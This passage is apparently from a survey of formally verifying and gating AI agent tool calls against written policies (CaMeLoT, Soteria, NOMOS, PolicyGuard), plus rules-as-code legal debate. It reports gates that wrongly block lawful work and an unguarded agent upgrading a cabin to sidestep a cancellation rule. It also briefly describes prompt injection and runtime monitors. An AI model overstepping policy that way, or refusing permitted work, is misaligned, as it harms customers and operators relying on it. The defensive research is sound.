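The rule is the complaint clause, cut down to consent alone: the supplier must not close a complaint until the customer has consented. To check the plan, a translator turns it into a *transition system*, a finite set of states with arrows showing which state can follow which. A common kind is the *Kripke structure*, which consists of the states, the possible starting states, the transitions, and a list of the atoms that are true in each state. The customer may answer yes or no, so the last tool call leads to two different states:

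```
State  Atoms true there   Next state
s0     (none)             s1
s1     open               s2
s2     close              s3 or s4
s3     asked, consent     s3
s4     asked              s4
```

The last two states lead back to themselves because runs in temporal logic never end. The rule becomes the "weak until" formula `¬close W consent`. A model checker then searches the transition system for a run that breaks the formula, and here it finds one:

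```
s0   close: no    consent: no
s1   close: no    consent: no
s2   close: yes   consent: no    rule broken
```

This run is the counterexample. The obvious repair is to swap the last two steps, but the checker rejects the new plan as well. Its counterexample is now a run in which the agent opens the complaint, the customer refuses consent, and the agent closes the complaint anyway. The plan needs a branch:

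```
1. openComplaint
2. askConsent
3. if the customer consents: closeComplaint
   otherwise: leave the complaint open
```

Every run of this plan satisfies the rule. The checker found the second counterexample only because the transition system included a refusal. If the translator had assumed that asking always produces consent, the swapped plan would have passed the check.

A SAT solver can do the searching. For runs of k steps, it receives the formula

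```
Init(s0) ∧ Trans(s0,s1) ∧ … ∧ Trans(s(k−1),sk) ∧ ¬Rule(s0,…,sk)
```

which describes a run that starts correctly, follows the plan's transitions and breaks the rule. If the solver can make the formula true, the values it finds are the counterexample. If it can't, no run of that length breaks the rule, although a longer one still might.

### When a language model writes both translations

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had a language model write both the transition system and the formula. They used a simplified version of the plan verification task from the planning benchmark PlanBench. The model only had to decide whether a plan was valid, whereas the original task requires explaining why a plan fails.

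The prompt contained one worked example. The language model had to turn each fact into a variable, set the starting values, and write each action with its preconditions and effects. Another variable, `stage`, kept the actions in order. The formula was `F(goal)`, meaning that the plan eventually reaches its goal. The model checker NuSMV then checked the plan against this formula. For comparison, the same language models judged the plans directly.

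| Model | Method | No verdict | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Model checking | 34.6% | 52.1% | 59.2% | 45.5% | 51.5 |
| | Direct | 0% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 80.0 |
| GPT-5 | Model checking | 6.9% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% | 96.3 |
| | Direct | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7 |

Direct judgement did better than model checking for both GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and model checking took two to three times as long. The scores leave out plans for which the generated files produced no verdict. If those plans count as errors, the accuracy of model checking falls to about 89% for GPT-5 and 34% for GPT-4o.

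Ramani and colleagues argue that model checking is still worthwhile because a language model's own judgement comes with no formal guarantee. But NuSMV proves only that the transition system GPT-5 wrote satisfies the formula GPT-5 wrote, and neither is guaranteed to match the English. The researchers found some cases where the generated system passed without fully reflecting the plan's intent. Because GPT-5 writes both the system and the formula, the same misunderstanding can also enter both. For example, if it took "consent" to mean that the customer had been asked, the swapped complaint plan would pass.

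Other evidence suggests such errors can be common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a standard planning language. Of its translations, 96.1% were well formed, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Newer models may do much better. The PlanBench experiment also tested only whether plans reach a goal, whereas most norms forbid something along the way.

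### CaMeLoT: ordinary code translates the plan

A language model doesn't have to translate the plan if the plan is already a program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against *prompt injection*, where someone hides instructions in an email or web page to hijack an agent. In CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, and CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before it runs.

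An ordinary program parses the Python code and creates states for its tool calls, branches and loops. It labels each state with the tools called so far and the source of each argument, for instance whether an email address came from the user or from an untrusted message. The program ignores the conditions on branches and loops, so the model checker, nuXmv, considers both branches and any number of repetitions. If nuXmv finds a counterexample, the program describes it in English and the planning model tries again, up to a set number of times.

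The policies are in CTL, a *branching-time* logic, which can distinguish between what happens on every path and what happens on at least one:

```
AG p   on every path, p holds in every state
AF p   on every path, p holds sooner or later
EF p   on at least one path, p holds sooner or later
```

One policy for a security team's agent requires it to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it creates:

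```
AG(createTicket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate))
```

A check on single calls can't easily enforce this, because the breach consists of a call that the agent never makes.

"At least one path" is useful for conditional requests. In one task, a user asks the agent to check recent transactions and change the password if something looks suspicious. The formula `AG(checkTransactions → EF updatePassword)` requires that the password change remain possible after the check, but not that it happen. Nikolaou and colleagues remark that linear temporal logic would have been enough for their examples, but it can't express this formula. Because the translation ignores conditions, a plan satisfies the formula even if the condition for changing the password can never be true.

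People write the standing policies in CTL by hand. For requirements in a user's request, Claude Haiku 4.5 fills in templates such as "b only after a", and ordinary code rejects unknown tools and produces the formula. On 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, the model identified exactly the right set of state-changing tools in 85. Nikolaou and colleagues also had four models write CTL directly. They counted a formula as usable if its syntax was valid and the names in it existed, even if the formula was wrong. The number of tasks where every formula was usable ranged from 12 for GPT-4.1 nano to 96 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

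When a plan passes, nuXmv has proved that its calls come in an acceptable order on every path and that the arguments covered by a policy come from acceptable sources. It has proved nothing about what the tools return. The policy called "Human approval before strong action" shows why this matters:

```
AG((isolateHost ∨ blockIP ∨ disableAccount) → approvalRequested)
```

The formula requires the agent to *request* approval, not to receive it. The paper's example of a safe plan requests approval, then disconnects the computer from the network in the next line without checking the answer. Unless the approval tool itself stops the plan after a refusal, the plan disconnects the computer even if approval is refused, which is the same mistake as asking a customer for consent and closing the complaint regardless.

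In a test with seven policies for the security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that Nikolaou and colleagues had altered to violate the policies, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This result is better evidence of what each system can express than of how often either would catch an agent's own mistakes. CaMeLoT also caught all four bad plans that a model wrote in response to requests designed to produce them.

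A run of the 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks gives better evidence of usefulness. The agent completed 42 tasks under both CaMeL and CaMeLoT, 7 only under CaMeL, and 9 only under CaMeLoT. Both systems blocked 17, and in the other 22 the plan didn't do what the user wanted. CaMeLoT works as an extra layer on top of CaMeL, so a task has to pass both, which on these figures would lower completion from 49 tasks to 42. The experiment mostly didn't allow repairs, which might have rescued some of the 7 tasks that only CaMeL let through. Nikolaou and colleagues report no running times, but they state that checking a realistic plan takes far less time than executing it.

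### Soteria: proofs about results as well as order

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, use a policy language that can refer to a tool's result. In their notation, the consent rule might read

```
∀ c: closeComplaint. ∃ d: askConsent.
     d ≺ c  ∧  d.id = c.id  ∧  d.result = yes
```

For every call c that closes a complaint, there must be an earlier call d that requested consent to close the same complaint and returned yes. A refused request doesn't satisfy the rule, and neither does consent to close a different complaint.

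A language model drafts these formulas from the written policy, along with a contract for each tool that states what must be true before the call and what will be true after it. People then check the drafts clause by clause and add what is missing. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. While auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected wrong formulas and added missing ones that the first round of checking had not caught.

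The planning model writes each plan as states and transitions, with a condition on each branch. Dafny, a program verifier, then tries to prove three things:

- **Tool preconditions.** Every tool call has valid inputs. If Σ(s) stands for everything known when the plan reaches state s, g for the condition on the branch and P for the tool's precondition, Dafny has to prove Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P.
- **Progress.** The plan can reach each of its steps and never gets stuck. One plan cancels a flight booking if it is at most 24 hours old and otherwise refuses. If it refused only bookings more than 48 hours old, a customer who booked 30 hours ago would leave it with no next step.
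- **Policy compliance.** Every possible run satisfies every policy formula. Dafny keeps an imaginary log of the calls and tests the formulas against it wherever the plan can end.

The cancellation plan fails the policy check. The airline's policy requires the agent to confirm that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the trip, and the plan never does this, so on some runs the imaginary log contains a cancellation but no earlier confirmation. Dafny reports the failure, and the planning model tries again, up to eight times.

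The proof covers the plan, but a language model still carries it out and may depart from it. Soteria's runtime component, SpecMonitor, therefore checks each proposed call against the tool contracts and the formulas, and blocks any call that would violate them. The agent is then shown which steps of the plan remain and can choose a different call. At the end of the task, SpecMonitor does a final check on actions that were required later, such as reading a file back after writing it. A strict mode allows only the calls in the verified plan, so it also blocks harmless extra calls, such as looking up a second reservation.

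He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 50 airline and 114 retail customer service tasks, and on 43 tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark that involve files and other tools. A task counted as a success if it was completed without breaking any formula. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria succeeded on 88.0% of the airline tasks, 90.4% of the retail tasks and 18.6% of the Toolathlon tasks. The best alternative for each benchmark reached 56.0%, 46.5% and 11.6%. With Soteria, none of the four models broke a formula. However, Opus finished fewer Toolathlon tasks with Soteria than without any safeguards, when it completed 30.2% if violations are ignored.

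An experiment on the airline tasks added Soteria's components one at a time. The first figure in each cell is the share of tasks without a violation, and the second is the success rate:

| Set-up | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 74% / 44% | 54% / 32% |
| Plus Dafny | 80% / 46% | 56% / 32% |
| Plus reusable, pre-verified sub-plans | 80% / 50% | 58% / 38% |
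| Plus SpecMonitor | 100% / 60% | 100% / 62% |

Plan verification removed few violations, and the runtime monitor removed the rest. With sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed full verification in 65 of 68 cases, so its remaining violations probably occurred mostly because the agent didn't follow the plan. A verified plan seems to help an agent recover after the monitor blocks a call, but the table has no row for the monitor without a plan, so it doesn't test this.

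Perfect conformance also doesn't show that the formulas match the airline's policy, because the monitor blocks calls using the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations. In one task, an agent without safeguards upgraded a customer to business class so that the reservation would qualify for cancellation, which He and colleagues call a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Yet their two formulas on cancellation would accept it if the agent confirmed that no flight had been flown and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade. The eligibility formula requires only an earlier lookup that shows a business-class booking.

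The gain in success also depends on how many attempts the planner gets. With only three retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% success (95% interval 46.3 to 55.3) over five runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. AgentSpec, a runtime monitor that uses no plan, averaged 48.0% (45.5 to 50.5).

On the airline tasks, planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn of the conversation, depending on the model, and between 4.7 and 8 seconds in the slowest 1% of turns. The monitor adds very little time because it compares the formulas with the actual list of calls and needs no solver. Soteria makes a new plan at every turn, which raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

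### Predicting the checker's verdict

All these methods need a formula for every rule. In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) try to avoid writing one for each new rule by training a small neural network to predict when a language model's judgement will match a model checker's.

They began with 400 plans for a simulated car and 15 traffic rules, such as yielding to pedestrians, each with a formula. For each plan, a language model judged in plain English whether it complied with one of the rules and explained why, and NuSMV gave the verdict on the formula. The network learned from the plan and the explanation to tell whether the two verdicts agreed. For a new rule without a formula, the language model gives its judgement, and RepV reverses it if the network predicts a disagreement. (The paper calls a plan "safe" when the verdicts agree, even if both find that the plan breaks the rule.)

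In one case, the language model classified a plan for crossing an intersection as breaking the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". RepV estimated a 97.1% probability that this classification was wrong, and NuSMV confirmed that the plan complied. Accuracy was at least 95% for the simulated car and a similar outdoor robot, and at least 90% for an indoor walking robot and a drone.

An error rate of up to 10% is high for a check that decides whether an agent may act. RepV also provides no counterexample to show the planner which step to change. A prediction takes about 2.5 seconds, mostly for the language model's judgement, while model checking took less than 0.1 seconds per plan. The stated probability comes from another 400 labelled plans and is reliable only for cases that resemble them. RepV's advantage is that it saves the work of writing formulas, but Yang and colleagues expect that it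 would need retraining for fields such as medicine or finance, so a phone company would first have to write formulas for many of its own rules.

### Long plans and unforeseen results

Each yes/no fact that the checker tracks can double the number of possible states. Model checkers such as nuXmv can often, but not always, avoid going through these states one by one. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies in their survey demonstrated model checking on realistic long tasks, such as repairing a large program, which may take hundreds of actions.

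How hard a plan is to check depends on more than the number of steps. The survey also describes AgentProof, a tool that checks fixed workflows for structural faults and for the order of steps. It checked workflows with up to 5,000 steps and other elements in less than a second. Checking becomes much harder when the rules depend on data and each tool can return many different results.

Dantas and colleagues ran their main search in May 2026, and a later repeat found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed, so "none" doesn't apply to the whole field. CaMeLoT and Soteria are also outside the 38 studies, but they don't close the gap. Soteria's plans had a median of eight states with sub-plans, and CaMeLoT's example for the security team has eight tool calls. Soteria also rejects any plan that returns to an earlier state, such as one that keeps asking a customer until they answer.

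A plan also covers only the results its author foresaw. The repaired complaint plan has one branch for yes and one for no. If the customer replies "close it once the refund arrives", neither branch fits, and the agent needs a new plan and a new check. That check must account for the calls already made. Otherwise it might reject a lawful closing because the customer consented under the old plan and the new plan doesn't include that step.

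According to Dantas and colleagues, most deployed agents decide their next steps as results come in, so there is no complete plan to check at the start. Checking each call just before it happens works for such agents, but it can't establish whether they will meet a later duty. For example, such a check could stop an agent from closing a complaint without consent, but it couldn't establish, when the agent opens the complaint, whether the agent will ask for consent.

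## How are written policies enforced while an agent acts?

An agent that chooses each step as results come in has no complete plan to check, so its tool calls must be checked one at a time. A *gate* is software between the agent and its tools that allows or blocks each call before it runs. Someone compiles the written policy into checks once, in advance, and attaches each check to the tools it concerns. When the agent calls a tool, the gate runs that tool's checks on the call's arguments and on facts from the conversation so far.

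### One refund rule, from sentence to verdict

τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, includes a retail policy under which the credit for a cancelled order may go only to the payment source. As Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) describe in *interwhen*, a language model turned this rule into one function and attached it to the tool that cancels orders:

```
tool:   cancel_order(order_id, refund_target)
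check:  check_refund_mode(order_id, payment_source, refund_target)
        passes if refund_target == payment_source
```

The tool call supplies the order number and the refund target. The payment source has to come from earlier in the conversation, for instance from looking up the order. Suppose a customer paid for order 1042 by credit card:

| Call | Payment source known to the gate | Result |
|---|---|---|
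| `cancel_order(1042, credit_card)` | Credit card | Allowed |
| `cancel_order(1042, gift_card)` | Credit card | Blocked |
| `cancel_order(1042, gift_card)` | Unknown | Allowed |

The blocked call never reaches the order system. The agent receives a short explanation and can try again with the right target. In the last row, the agent has not looked up the order, so the check lacks an input and returns "unknown". interwhen then lets the agent continue. A second rule that requires a lookup before any cancellation would prevent this.

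### Rules that block their own preconditions

A gate applies a badly written rule to the letter. To find out how often models write such rules, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built a compiler with four passes:

1. **Parse.** An ordinary program splits the policy into clauses.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes rules for each clause, in five separate runs.
3. **Resolve.** An ordinary program repairs or rejects defective proposals and keeps the rules that most runs agree on.
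4. **Materialize.** The program writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

The model only picks a condition, such as `user_confirmed`, from a vocabulary that people wrote beforehand, and names the tools to guard. A prohibition blocks a tool call while its condition holds, and a precondition blocks a call until its condition holds.

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start, by email or by name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never use any tool. To fix this, the third pass uses a table to find which tools can satisfy each condition and exempts them from the rule.

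In other proposals, the condition depended on an argument that the tool doesn't take. For instance, the model attached a clause about travel insurance to the tool that changes flights. That condition could never be evaluated properly, so the gate would have permanently blocked the tool.

| Proposed rules | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Total from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Blocked the tool that satisfies the rule | 0 | 4 |
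| Required confirmation for merely looking something up | 5 | 0 |
| Read an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| Needed a tool that doesn't exist | 5 | 0 |
| Covered all tools and could not be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| **Defective in one of these ways** | **29 (37%)** | **7 (13%)** |
| Enforced after repair, voting and merging | 10 | 5 |

The model read each policy five times, so one recurring mistake can count five times, and the 29 airline defects may be only a handful of different errors. In a separate batch compiled without any of these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. With the checks, every rule could work, but the test of whether a rule could work looked for the same faults as the checks.

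These runs used Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, but a much larger model also made such errors. One of the larger model's rules required authentication on airline tasks, which have no authentication tool, so it would have blocked all 14 tools.

### Rules that work but mean something else

The third pass checks each rule against the list of tools but not against the meaning of the policy, so it can miss a mistranslated rule. In a trial on a telecom policy, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a rule that banned payment requests when a bill was overdue, which is the only time they should be sent. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations of an agent that ran without a gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests (96%) in successful conversations, above their alarm threshold of 90%.

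A subtler error stayed below that threshold. "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a ban on using the flight-changing tool for such tickets. But the same tool also changes the cabin, so the gate refused upgrades that the policy allows. The researchers' hand-written checker for counting violations contained the same mistake and counted those upgrades as violations. They found the error only when a language model reviewed individual refusals against the full policy.

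The compiler also left out some rules, including any about where a refund for returned goods may go. The hand-written checker didn't fully cover that clause at first either. When Yu and colleagues added it to the checker, along with a ban on exchanging an item for itself, the measured violation rate under the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. They also cite figures for AgentSpec, the runtime monitor that Soteria's developers used for comparison. For robots and similar agents, the rules that a language model wrote for AgentSpec had 96% precision and 71% recall, so omissions were a bigger problem than false alarms.

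Despite these limits, the gate prevented most violations that the checker could detect. Among calls that change data, the share that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. The starting rates are lower if the confirmation rule is read as allowing one "yes" to cover several announced changes: 36.8% on airline tasks and 13.6% on retail tasks.

### What a Lean proof covers

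Bhat and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee for the checks themselves. In one version of interwhen, a language model writes a specification of each policy rule in Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. The model then writes the checker and a proof that the checker agrees with the specification on every input. If Lean rejects the proof, the model tries again. The resulting chain has three links:

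```
written policy → specification    a person compares them
specification  → checker          Lean verifies the proof
conversation   → facts            a program or a language model extracts them
```

Suppose the model mistranslates the refund rule into a specification that allows refunds to any payment method on the customer's account. A checker that accepts the gift card then matches the specification, and Lean accepts the proof. The proof means people don't have to review the checker's code, but they still have to compare the specification with the policy.

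Yu and colleagues' VeriGuard has the same limit. A language model writes policy code in Python, and a verifier proves that each function meets a formal contract. At run time, another model call matches the agent's data to the function's arguments, but the proof doesn't cover that step.

A program reads tool names and arguments directly, and a small model extracts other values from the customer's messages. In Bhat and colleagues' tests, the small model made no errors on 398 values, though a true error rate of up to about 0.75% would be consistent with that result.

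They tested several sets of checks on 114 telecom tasks in which the agent, Qwen3-30B, received the customer's information at the start:

| Checks | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| From the written policy | 42.1% |
| Plus rules learned from earlier runs | 71.1% |
| Plus steps that a model expects from the request | 87.7% |
| The same, with Lean-verified policy checks | 83.8% |

The written policy accounts for only about 10 of the 55 points gained. Some of the rules learned from earlier runs change the policy to match the benchmark. For example, the policy allowed an agent to add "at most 2GB" of data, but the benchmark required exactly 2GB. Checking for exactly 2GB raises the score, but it would also stop a customer from adding 1GB, which the written policy permits.

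### Reading the original policy at every call

A language model can also judge each call without any compiled rule. In *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, June 2026), a second model receives the written policy, the conversation and the proposed call whenever the agent proposes a call that would change data. The second model allows the call or blocks it with a message that names the missing step, such as asking the customer to confirm.

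They mainly argue that the call alone often contains too little information. A booking call looks the same whether or not the customer has agreed to it, so a check based only on the call must be wrong in one of the two cases. By their count, 29 of 43 airline requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. When they hid the conversation from the second model, the agent completed none of 104 attempts at tasks that required a change, compared with 26% when the second model could read it.

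Kang and colleagues compared two versions of PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, which compiles a policy into Python checks that don't see the conversation. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of 50 airline tasks that the agent got right in all four trials, and the second is the share for the 26 tasks that required a change:

| Check before each change | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
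|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% / 19% | 72% / 50% | 48% / 23% |
| ToolGuard | 52% / 19% | 58% / 19% | 44% / 12% |
| PolicyGuard, original policy | 48% / 8% | 74% / 54% | 50% / 27% |
| PolicyGuard, policy plus checklist | 58% / 19% | 78% / 58% | 60% / 23% |

A language model derives the checklist from the policy, with separate items for each tool. The checklist helped most when the second model also had the policy. With GPT-5.4, the second model blocked 60% of proposed changes when it had only the checklist and 44% when it had both, because the full text helps it identify items that don't apply. Using both gained only two to five tasks over using the policy alone, and Kang and colleagues don't claim that this difference is statistically established. On retail and telecom, using both gained one task out of 114 each over having no check.

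The objection about missing context applies only partly to NOMOS, because its gate records facts from the customer's messages and from tool results. But the gate uses fixed tests to recognize those facts, and in one case it blocked a request to "add an event" to a calendar because "add" wasn't on its list of verbs. A language model is unlikely to make that mistake, but it makes others. When Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 160 calls, it said four times that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window.

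According to both papers, ShieldAgent uses a model to extract rules from policy documents into a network that combines them by probability, and a model also helps apply the rules at run time. ShieldAgent was built for web tasks, and Kang and colleagues point out that it cannot interpret what a customer has agreed to.

### Compliance and completed tasks

A gate can reduce violations by stopping the agent from acting. On airline tasks, Gemma made 116 changes with NOMOS and 353 without it, yet its success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6% with NOMOS. Llama 3.3 70B's success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, though it made only 28 changes in 250 runs.

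A likely reason is that refusing is the right response in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, according to Kang and colleagues' classification, so an agent that never changed anything would probably score close to 48%. The higher success rates under NOMOS are therefore weak evidence that the agents can still complete lawful changes. On retail tasks, where the agent made nearly as many changes with the gate as without it, the success rate barely changed (52.4% to 50.2%).

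Yu and colleagues also measured how enforcement affected ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, without attacks. They wrote a one-page policy for each area. These policies mostly restricted the agent to recipients, links and other targets the user had named.

| Area | Completed without gate | Completed with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Email, calendar and files | 87.5% | 65.0% |
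| Slack messages | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The losses in travel and banking could be due to chance. Losses were largest on the Slack tasks because users often make requests without giving the link, such as asking for a summary of an article that a colleague posted. In banking, the gate blocked a bill payment when the account number appeared only in the bill. The policy requires blocking that payment, so a more accurate translation would not help.

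An automatic repair caused much of the drop in task completion on Slack. Before the repair, the agent completed 57.1% of the tasks, but some rules checked an argument that the tools lack, and such rules never blocked anything in this version of the gate. The repair replaced the inactive condition with a broader one, and completion fell to 14.3%. Enforcing a policy can therefore seem to have little effect on task completion because part of the policy isn't being enforced.

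### Cross-checking compliance tests with a solver

Measuring any of these systems requires tests that reflect the policy. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, May 2026) generates such tests from procedural manuals. It grades the record of an agent's tool calls after the task and doesn't block calls.

For each part of a manual, a language model writes two things separately: a set of checks for a particular task, and a "world model" that states what must hold before each tool call and what changes after it. The SMT solver Z3 then looks for two kinds of disagreement:

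```
too lenient?  a sequence of calls that passes every check
              but breaks a precondition in the world model
too strict?   a sequence of calls that the world model allows
              and that fails exactly one check
```

Suppose the checks for a manual on ordering office equipment only require the agent to assign a warehouse worker to fetch a monitor, but the world model requires the agent to check the inventory first. The solver, Z3, returns a sequence that assigns the worker immediately. A language model decides whether the checks or the world model is wrong and proposes a repair, in this case adding a check that the inventory lookup comes first. Z3 then searches again. After five rounds, people can review any remaining conflicts.

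Of 703 generated tests in six areas, 285 survived. The researchers inspected every test that passed automatically and found none where the checks and the world model shared an invented rule, which is encouraging because GPT-5.4 wrote both. But the search covers only sequences of up to 16 calls, and the first query tests preconditions only for tools that the checks mention. If the checks never mention purchase orders, that query can't reveal a missing ban on them.

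The tests also show that gates can't prevent every failure. When six models attempted the 285 tasks, 76% of the failed checks involved a call that the agent never made. A gate can enforce some of these calls by blocking a later step until the agent has made them, but it can't enforce a required last step, such as notifying the customer, because there is no later step to block.

### How the designs compare

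| | NOMOS | interwhen | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The same facts and call always give the same verdict | With Lean, each checker matches its specification | None, because a model judges each call |
| Source of facts | Tool results and customer messages, read by fixed tests | Tool calls read by a program, other values by a model | The whole conversation, read by a model |
| If a fact is missing | A precondition blocks, a prohibition allows | Allows | The model decides |
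| Wrongful blocks | Lawful cabin upgrades | More likely when the policy is vague | Some lawful changes, especially without the checklist |
| Missed violations | 3 of 116 airline changes, 40 of 582 retail changes | No count per call | None of 14 with GPT-5.4, 1 of 4 with Sonnet, 1 of 19 with Gemini |
| Delay | About 3 microseconds per check | Checks run alongside the agent, but changes wait for a verdict | One model call per change |

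The missed-violation figures are not comparable across columns. NOMOS's figures count rule-breaking changes out of those the gate let through. PolicyGuard's figures count the calls it allowed out of all proposed changes in tasks the agent should have refused. Kang and colleagues caution that not every such call breaks the policy.

Only Yu and colleagues directly compare the gate with a model-based checker, using their own reconstruction of a checker like PolicyGuard. Success rates did not differ significantly, but an average conversation took 37.1 seconds with the model-based checker and 21.3 seconds with the gate. When a small local model did the checking, the share of tasks completed in all five trials fell to 16%, compared with 32% for the gate.

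Kang and colleagues note that a model-based checker and fixed rules can both run before each change. A company could use a compiled rule to check the refund target by comparing two values, and a model to judge whether the customer agreed to the cancellation. If either check can block a call, fewer violations get through, but more legitimate calls are blocked because each check makes its own mistakes.

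## Who answers for a formal rule that a machine wrote?

The invented rule on deleting personal data leaves open whether either of its two conditions is enough or both must hold, so a hospital that wants to run it as a program must choose between "or" and "and". *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* points out that every formalization involves such choices of interpretation, and that a language model's choices are opaque to the person reviewing them.

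Legal systems already determine who may choose. The legislature can amend the text, and a court can decide what it means in a dispute. A data protection authority can publish its view, which a court may reject. Until one of them acts, the hospital chooses at its own risk. The company that supplied the language model has no authority to choose, although its model may have written the "or".

The parties to a contract can agree on what their words mean and whether the English text or the code prevails. A company can say what it meant by its own refund policy, but customers who have already bought under it can dispute that. The company probably can't blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible when its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible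 for its own actions.

### Aid, official interpretation or law

Suppose the telecommunications regulator publishes a formal version of the complaint clause that contains the four permissions but not the ban. A supplier relies on it and closes complaint 417. Whether the supplier did anything wrong depends on the standing of the formal version:

| Standing | What prevails in a conflict | Closing complaint 417 |
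|---|---|---|
| An aid | The written clause | Unlawful, and the supplier took the risk |
| An official interpretation | The written clause, if someone challenges the interpretation | Unlawful, though the regulator could hardly punish a supplier for following its advice |
| The binding text | The code | Lawful until the legislature corrects the code |

A legislature could also make both versions equally binding. EU legislation works this way in 24 languages, and when two versions differ, the Court of Justice compares them and considers the purpose of the rule. Code would be harder to reconcile with English. If the text requires a reply within "a reasonable time" and the code sets a limit of 14 days, a judge would struggle to apply both.

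Governments don't always make the standing of coded rules clear. GovCMS, the Australian government's shared platform for websites, offers agencies tools for coding their rules. Its *Introducing Rules as Code* (2025) says the coded rules exist alongside the legislation and don't replace it, which makes them an aid. But its *Rules as Code (RaC)* promises people "the same authoritative answer" wherever they ask. Someone who follows a wrong answer will want to know which description applies.

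### The "rules as code" debate

The phrase "rules as code" comes from New Zealand. In early 2018, the government's Service Innovation Lab brought together tax officials, a policy analyst, legislative drafters and a software developer for three weeks. Its *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* describes the usual route from law to software as a series of translations. Drafters write the law, analysts and lawyers turn it into business rules, and developers turn those into code. Each group works without full knowledge of the previous step, and the people in the middle answer only to their own organisation.

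The lab proposed that these groups write the policy, the legal text and the rules together. Questions such as whether a rule means "or" or "and" would then come up while someone could still change the text. The team tested the idea only briefly, on two existing laws, and concluded that not all legislation is suitable.

Mohun and Roberts (2020), in *Cracking the Code*, turned this into a general proposal that governments publish an official machine-readable version of some rules alongside the text. Every business that needs a rule in its software now translates it separately. An official version would save that work and make the results more consistent. The paper is an OECD working paper and doesn't represent the organisation's official view. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, notes that people still disagree about what rules as code is or should be.

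Coding a policy can also improve its text. GovCMS worked with 13 agencies on 16 prototypes over 18 months, and its *Turning policy in to logic* reports that translating a policy often exposed ambiguities and gaps.

The legal scholar Joe McIntyre objects that coders would gain power that belongs to judges. Mohun and Roberts quote his argument that applying legislation by machine "replaces the evolving values of the judiciary with the values of the programmer". A program keeps applying the interpretation written into it, even in new circumstances where a judge could adapt it.

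Mohun and Roberts reply that every business rule system already contains somebody's interpretation of the law, and that a public one is easier to examine than thousands of private ones. This is a good argument for publishing the code but a weaker one for making it official, because a mistake in one company's software affects that company's customers, while a mistake in the official version affects everyone who uses it. Mohun and Roberts leave open whether the government would be liable to a business that relied on such a mistake. They also suggest that less ambiguous rules might make some appeals unnecessary, but appeals are one of the main ways people discover mistranslations.

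In a New Zealand study, Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes argue that Parliament should not enact legislation in code, because this would undermine the courts and give the executive too much power (New Zealand Law Foundation, *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future*, 2021). They still consider coded models of the law useful, provided that the written law prevails. Some New Zealand laws already let agencies make decisions with "automated electronic systems". The researchers want Parliament to give more guidance on how to judge whether such a system is reliable, including whether it interprets the law reliably. That guidance would suit a rule written by a language model just as well as one written by an official.

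### Trials with language models

There is little public evidence from governments that have had language models draft the code. GovCMS's published method turns plain English into structured questions and then into code, and doesn't mention language models. New Zealand's legislative drafting office tested a model on a related task. Apolitical reports that the model wrote first drafts of the explanatory notes for amendment bills, which a human drafter could then review and build on. Writing such a note requires working out how each provision changes the existing law, as does updating a formal rule. But a reader can check the note against the bill, while a faulty rule may decide thousands of cases before anyone looks at it.

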